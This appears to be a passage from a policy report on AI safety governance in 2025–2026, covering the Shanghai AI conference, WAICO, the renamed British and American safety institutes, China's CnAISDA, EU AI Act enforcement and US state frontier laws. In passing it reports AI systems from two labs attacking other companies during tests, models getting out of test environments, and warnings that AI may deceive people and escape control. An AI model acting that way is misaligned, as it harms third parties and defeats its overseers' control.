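Speakers at the 2025 conference in Shanghai had been more explicit than Xi was a year later. That year the conference held its first plenary session on safety, a three-hour event organised by CnAISDA. The three main forums in 2024 had covered governance, industry and science. One speaker at the safety plenary was Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that evaluates models and helps set standards. Yu warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

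Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, spoke in the main forum. He warned that an AI system in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. The Action Plan that the conference released mentions neither of these dangers, although by July 2025 people with access to China's leaders were talking publicly about frontier risks.

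Concordia AI also counted the smaller events and found 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, up from 15 in 2024, out of more than 100 each year. The count barely changed, but safety gained a place among the main sessions. Concordia hosts one of these forums, so it had no obvious reason to play down the growth.

Many well-known Western researchers took part in the 2025 conference. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, gave speeches, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins joined a panel. Hinton also met Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official accounts of Hinton's meetings with Chinese officials don't include the specific risks they discussed. In the days before the conference, Hinton, Bengio and leading Chinese scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus", warning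 that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control" and asking for red lines that outsiders can verify. The signatories were mostly academics, so the statement doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

European officials also attended. Anne Bouverot, the French president's AI envoy, told the opening ceremony that the need for global action was urgent, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*.

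The companies building the most capable American models were less well represented. Concordia's account of the 2025 programme lists professors and former leaders of Google and Microsoft, but no executive from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Thome describes a longer decline in American representation. Elon Musk took part regularly until 2025, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt came that year, but neither attended in 2026, nor did Hinton. Low attendance by the leading American companies limits what the forums can achieve, because any shared test or red line would need the cooperation of the laboratories it covered.

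Foreign safety researchers still took part. Bengio, former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson and UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill spoke at Concordia's 2026 forum on the safety of frontier models and agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The whole conference had 432 foreign guest speakers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

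By then the conversation had moved towards agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Samm Sacks, another DigiChina contributor, heard debates about whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, told the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone that he was hearing more about cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure. He said many experts feared that threats were developing faster than society's defences.

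How far this reached regulators is disputed, even within the report by Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues from the 2026 conference. Triolo saw a "major evolution" since 2025 and quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. Regulators paid comparatively little attention to biological and chemical misuse. Loss of control was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were giving it more thought.

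Triolo spent much of his time with organisations that study safety, while Graylin's contacts included developers who regard the existing rules as a burden, so both could be right about the people they met. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report that falls between the two positions. In it, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

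### WAICO

China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation (WAICO) at the 2025 conference, and foreign minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to the Chinese government, the agreement commits WAICO to promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

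For now, WAICO looks mainly like a body for spreading AI. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian business site's summary of the agreement, lists the exchange of experience and technology, the alignment of national strategies, joint research and education, and the use of AI in industry and medicine. The summary mentions no duty to test models, report accidents or limit what members may build. WAICO could take up such work later, for instance by helping a country without its own testing laboratory to check an imported model.

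Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on the first day, among them Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Klerk.ru later reported 38 signatories and said the agreement enters into force on 26 November 2026. It gives the same date for the Russian government decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two, so the date needs confirmation from China, which holds the official copy.

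Graylin weighs two interpretations of WAICO. One is that China is creating a rival institution that will set standards before the UN can. The other is that China is paying for training and computing power that the UN also wants poorer countries to have. He thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what the organisation will do. WAICO is not a frontier safety organisation under either interpretation.

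### The exchange at the Security Council

When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2025, China supported global governance of the technology. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, rejected it. The disagreement was about who should have authority over AI, which is a separate matter from how dangerous AI is, although Yaqi Li took it as a reversal of roles. A government can refuse any role for the UN and still test models at home for their ability to help make a pathogen. It is also possible to favour the UN mainly because one expects more support there, and the Shanghai Declaration suggests that this motive plays some part in China's position. The declaration calls for the UN to be the "main channel" in the same sentence that demands more representation for developing countries, and it proposes no UN inspection of models.

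China's priorities are also close to those of most governments. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin reports that most of the non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments put capacity-building first.

Some Chinese scholars accept half of the role-reversal claim. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report for the 2026 Shanghai conference, Yao (2026) writes that Western countries have "gradually de-emphasized AI safety" internationally, citing the Paris and New Delhi summits and the renamed British and American institutes. The report describes development as the central theme of national AI policy everywhere since 2025, with China's AI Plus programme among its examples, and Yao doesn't say that China moved in the opposite direction from the West.

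### What the two countries wrote for readers at home

Speeches in Shanghai and New York address an international audience. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, left out international declarations for this reason and compared what each country's government and companies had written mainly for domestic readers. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They took 430 passages from these and sorted them by the risk or form of governance each discussed. They then graded the overlap between the two countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. Two researchers made each judgement separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The team did not formally measure how often the researchers agreed.

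The overlap was strong on only two risks, unreliable systems and a lack of transparency for users. It was weak on privacy and moderate on the rest, including the dangerous capabilities that matter most for frontier safety. Both countries' documents mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but the American ones did so more often and treated the risk differently. Biden's executive order focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already do using the internet. A CAICT test grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography under "content security". A model could pass such a test by refusing to discuss chemicals, even if a skilled user could still get the information out of it.

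The difference was wider on loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade oversight, but said the subject was "undeniably" much more common in the United States. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 version of its generative AI standard but removed the reference from a later draft.

The study predates the supposed exchange of roles, so it cannot show whether one took place, but it does provide a baseline. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the order that Trump revoked in January 2025. A new comparison using only policies still in force would lose much of the American government's material on frontier risk.

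## What the government AI safety institutes were renamed, funded and asked to do

In the first half of 2025, Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, and China launched a counterpart with "safety" in its English name. The names fit the role-reversal claim very well, but they are weaker evidence than the testing of advanced models, which takes money, specialist staff and a developer willing to share the model. Renaming an institute costs almost nothing.

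Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The table compares them with CnAISDA, the Chinese network. The details on CnAISDA are as of June 2025 and come from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews. Most of the details on the American centre come from *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 2026).

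| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal status** | Part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026 | Unit of the Commerce Department | Network of existing institutions with an unclear tie to the government |
| **Staff** | More than 100 full-time | "Tiny", with recent departures and no permanent director | Apparently none of its own |
| **Budget** | About £60 million a year, with £120 million more promised | $10 million a year | Apparently none of its own |
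| **Access to models** | Tests leading models before release, with the developers' consent | Voluntary agreements; a role in federal testing before release | None as a network, though some members test models |
| **Power to compel developers** | None | None | None |
| **Published work** | Cyber evaluations, persuasion research, a warning about loss of control | Stopped publishing its reports on models by August 2026 | A six-point initiative at its launch |

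### The British institute

The government's first remit for the institute, in 2023, was to "explore all the risks", from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", according to eWeek's report on the name change.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. He wanted it to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

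Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with removing some subjects and adding a team. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the government mostly removed subjects the institute was doing little work on.

On paper, the institute kept all the main parts of frontier safety under its new name. Kyle had left loss of control out of his examples, which could have meant a retreat from that subject. Ten days later, however, he told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the institute would test models "open or closed" (Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025*).

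Some critics worried more about the institute's new partners than its name. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the defence partnership, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses that make them risky for military use. The press release on the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow, which raises a related problem because the government was seeking economic help from a company whose models it tests.

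The AI Security Institute has since done a good deal of security work, as its new name suggests. In 2026 it compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. The two best recent open-weight models, both Chinese, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before a new hacking skill becomes available to everyone. The institute has also published a study in *Science* on how AI models persuade people, which is not clearly a matter of national security or crime.

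In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology ministry and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office (UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*). He also created an AI Taskforce there to run overall strategy and promote growth. In September the government appointed Jade Leung as both the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). These changes give the institute more direct access to the prime minister, but also place it closer to the people whose job is to promote the use of AI.

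The strongest evidence that the institute still works on loss of control is a letter it sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026, 21 months after "safety" was removed from its name. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham had the letter published the next day and read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee.

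The British institute's funding has grown too. Singer and colleagues put its original budget at £50 million a year. The Associated Press reported that the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British figure, which implies about $80 million, or roughly £60 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which doesn't give the period. That would triple a £60 million annual budget if spent in one year, or raise it by about two-thirds if spread over three. Burnham's office later cited £500 million for a package that included testing frontier AI and protecting schools and hospitals from cyberattacks, which may overlap with the £120 million.

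The institute still cannot make a company hand over a model. Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" but only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. The institute depends on developers' goodwill for early access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them, although the letter to Burnham suggests that this has not stopped it from speaking out.

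### The American centre

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance US innovation" while keeping commercial systems secure.

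The new tasks were less of a break than Lutnick's language. As Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* summarised them, CAISI would:

- help companies write voluntary standards on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the misuse of chemical technologies
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security
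- examine foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) and other covert malicious behaviour
- guard against what the administration considered overregulation by foreign governments.

The first two tasks cover much of frontier safety, but the list does not mention a developer losing control of its own model. Singer and colleagues judged that CAISI had kept many of its predecessor's core functions and saw some reason for "cautious optimism". The voluntary agreements also continued a practice from the Biden administration, when leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute and follow government testing guidelines, though they had no legal duty to do so.

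In mid-2025 the American change looked much like the British one. In 2026 the two bodies diverged, more in leadership, money and openness than in their formal tasks. The Trump administration hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent standards agency also became its acting director. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Even OpenAI, whose models such a body would test, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

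Testing continued. On 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had breached other companies, a White House official said the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. The official did not immediately explain how the government would measure those abilities or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*), so outsiders could not judge how demanding the tests were.

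The second renaming was even less significant than the first. In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order applies the new term to the same technologies that federal law already called AI, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* pointed out.

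A change in who supervises the centre could matter much more. In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who had rejected global AI governance at the UN, and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

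Critics of the centre's planned move fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Britain moved its institute to the centre of government in 2026, and the institute later published a warning about loss of control, so being close to political leaders does not by itself stop a testing body from publishing warnings. The halt in American publications is more worrying, particularly because it came before the planned move.

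At the end of 2026, CAISSI still evaluated advanced models and had a role in the administration's framework for testing them before release. How much its findings count is unclear, because the administration relies heavily on companies to check themselves. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that companies had promised, under a voluntary accord from September, to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing plays when companies can choose their own evaluators.

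The work is also getting harder for a body of this size. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the flight was booked may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so the tester has to examine every step. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

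### China's counterpart

CnAISDA brings together universities, government-backed research centres and research groups inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer and colleagues name these participants, among others:

- **Tsinghua University**, the centre of the network, where CnAISDA has its listed address and telephone number
- **The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT**, three research bodies that also test models
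- **The China Center for Information Industry Development**, a ministry body with little previous connection to AI, which may be there to handle administration or to represent industrial development.

CnAISDA's main task is to represent China abroad, especially to other safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself or do other work in China. It had no apparent budget, staff or research teams of its own, and its website was only in English. Several of its members tested models for problems ranging from damage to China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the tests was sometimes unclear. CnAISDA therefore gave existing experts a common platform but didn't add much testing capacity.

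The initiative came largely from those experts. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and the British and American institutes gave them a model to copy. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to the idea of a Chinese institute. The party called for AI safety oversight in July. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions and websites, hoping to become the official institute, and forming a network avoided a choice between them. In September the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi showed a slide at the UN with nearly the same name that the network later used, and CnAISDA debuted alongside the Paris summit the following February.

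Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicly championed CnAISDA, said the network's founders had "government support", but nobody has established which ministry provided it. Singer and colleagues think Beijing probably backed CnAISDA mainly to have a place in international discussions, while the experts behind it appear genuinely worried about AI safety.

Their launch document supports that view of the experts. It discusses "catastrophic or existential risks to humans" and ways to stop dangerous models from spreading, which makes it more explicit about frontier risk than the Shanghai Declaration or the Action Plan. France and India had launched their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA was closer than either of them to the original British and American institutes in its concern with extreme risks.

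The network's English and Chinese texts differ. The English launch document calls for early warning thresholds for such systems, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. The network's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. That possibility makes the English name weak evidence of the network's priorities.

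CnAISDA later organised the safety plenary at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. This was a more prominent role than setting up a website and holding a launch event, but it still involved convening people rather than testing models.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the promise at Seoul to link these bodies. The United States was its first chair. China had not signed the Seoul texts and was not a founding member. The network was meant to help governments test models in compatible ways, so that each country could use the others' findings.

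American money for the network of institutes was in doubt within months of Trump's return. The United States had pledged $11 million, but $3.8 million of that was to come through its foreign aid agency, USAID, which the administration largely dismantled. The founding director of the American institute had also resigned. The number of institutes kept growing, to ten jurisdictions by the Paris summit, but the newer ones focused less on catastrophic risks. The change in Washington therefore weakened a network whose members already had less of a common purpose.

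Some foreign institutes have dealt with Chinese organisations separately. By mid-2025 the British institute had contacted several, and Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-team tests. Working with the Americans is harder because the academy is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. Some American officials also fear that technical cooperation on safety would help China improve its models for military use.

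Britain now wants to work through the G20, which includes both China and the United States. Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

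## Frontier AI law in the European Union and US states

The British and American institutes test models only when developers agree, but the number of legally binding duties on frontier developers grew after the Paris summit of February 2025. The EU's duties began to apply that August, and California, New York and Illinois later enacted their own. The US federal government, by contrast, had already dropped Biden's reporting rules and then repeatedly tried to override the states. Britain has passed no frontier AI law.

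### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this means a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's wide reach, or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so the definition covers more than frontier safety.

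The law firm Steptoe explains that a model can fall into this category in two ways. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The Commission can also designate a model, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An open licence does not exempt a developer from the systemic-risk duties, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Both points matter for Chinese developers of open-weight models.

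The developer of such a model must do five main things, which European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* and Arab48 describe:

- notify the Commission that the model exists
- evaluate it, including with adversarial tests that look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it
- assess the systemic risks and reduce them
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
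- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have a transition period.

The Act doesn't explain how to carry out a good risk assessment. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to systemic risk. That chapter singles out harmful manipulation and the three dangers at the core of frontier safety: CBRN weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks.

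Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory. *Article 55, EU AI Act* requires a developer that neither signs the Code nor follows a European standard to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

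### What the EU delayed and dropped

The EU also retreated in places. On the last day of the Paris summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to cut bureaucracy around regulation. Within hours, the Commission said it was dropping its proposed AI Liability Directive (Hersey, 2025, *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*). The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court, which might have given developers more reason to prevent harm. It had never become law, so dropping it removed no existing duty.

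The larger retreat came in July 2026 with a law known as the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends on what a system is used for rather than on how capable the underlying model is. Software that screens job applicants is one example. The new dates are in European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| Duties | Earlier start | Start after the Omnibus |
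|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | No change |

The delay does not cover the frontier duties. Article 113 of the AI Act sets the dates when its different parts start to apply. The Omnibus rewrote the provisions there on banned practices and high-risk systems but did not change the one on general-purpose models. The official reason for the postponement was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which mainly affected the high-risk rules.

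The Omnibus made one small change to the Code of Practice. The Commission could previously approve such a code through a formal legal act, but it can now only publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The regulation describes codes as having "limited legal effect".

In other respects the Omnibus gave more power to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office is now the sole supervisor of most AI products that run on their developer's own model. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, order the company to keep documents, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to force cooperation. From December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, though this ban has little to do with frontier safety.

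In the Omnibus, the EU gave companies more time to comply with its rules on hiring software and medical devices but kept the rules on the most dangerous models on schedule. People who saw the Omnibus as a sign that Europe was giving up on AI safety were therefore only partly right.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission could not enforce the frontier duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*; cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

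The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests are legally binding, and a company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. A second set, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients but did not say which set they received, so it isn't clear whether any Chinese developer had to answer the safety questions.

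The AI Office faced a harder case in 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems attacked other companies during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that Brussels was looking into the two companies. On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

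Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, which would limit the usefulness of their incident reports.

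*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to these cases. The duties fall on providers that place a model on the market, and some of the models were still in testing. According to a Commission official in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules to testing as such, but considers that they apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was one of the targets.

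If the courts accept that reading, the Act covers some of the most worrying behaviour seen so far. Otherwise, a developer could run a dangerous model internally for months before the EU's frontier duties applied.

Several outlets called the Commission's questions an investigation, but Virkkunen said in November that the first step is always a request for information and that opening investigations was "also possible". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported later that month that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

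### Three state laws on one pattern

California's legislature approved a bill called SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder successor that the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The veto came before Trump's election and the new law after it, the opposite of what one would expect if the whole United States had turned away from safety.

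SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", defined partly by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The risks include cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons, according to a summary on the bill tracker BillTrack50. This definition is much closer to frontier safety than the EU's definition of systemic risk.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three laws share a core template, including definitions and thresholds.

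| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same approach | Same approach |
| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | As in California, plus an independent audit every year |
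| **Serious incidents** | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Enforced by** | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

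The state laws use the same computing threshold as Biden's revoked order. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would count as a systemic risk in the EU but fall outside all three state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed the state threshold today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also says that the laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use. On paper, that could include a large Chinese company.

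California's law covers developers' internal use of frontier models, an area that is in dispute in Europe. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, by default every three months, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law therefore applies to dangers a model can pose before its release. But the developer makes the assessment and writes the summary, so a company that underestimates the risk will also understate it to the state.

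Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check that they comply. The law firm Latham & Watkins says this duty has "no analog in California or New York law". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the late start gives companies time to build one compliance programme for all three states. Illinois also barred its cities and counties from regulating AI, a restriction similar to the one Congress has considered placing on the states.

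Two more California laws from 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with outside checks on AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state. Neither bill, in that early form, required frontier developers to undergo an audit. Both addressed how to decide who is competent and independent enough to do the auditing, a problem Illinois will also face.

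### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop state AI laws by adding a ten-year ban on them to a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous", an approach the AI Action Plan had suggested in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes these events.

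An executive order can't cancel a state law, but political pressure sometimes works. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill much like California's, and called it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

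Colorado also gave way, though its 2024 AI Act was a different kind of law, dealing mainly with discrimination when companies use AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker version based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

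Lawmakers in Colorado, like those in the EU, loosened or postponed rules on everyday uses of AI, while the frontier laws in Europe, California, New York and Illinois survived. Cost is one likely reason, since rules on hiring software affect thousands of businesses, whereas the frontier laws affect a few very large companies, several of which already publish safety frameworks.

Other federal efforts continued through 2026:

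- **March.** The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **June.** Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A letter from 203 state lawmakers opposed the three-year freeze.
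- **July.** The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no such authority.

Later in July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the bill threatened frontier safety law more directly than the attack on Colorado had.

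The November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, changed the bill's prospects. Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and Trump could veto any bill that passed.

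At the start of December 2026, nobody had managed to override the three state frontier laws. The federal government had no binding frontier safety law of its own, and its September accord with AI companies was voluntary.

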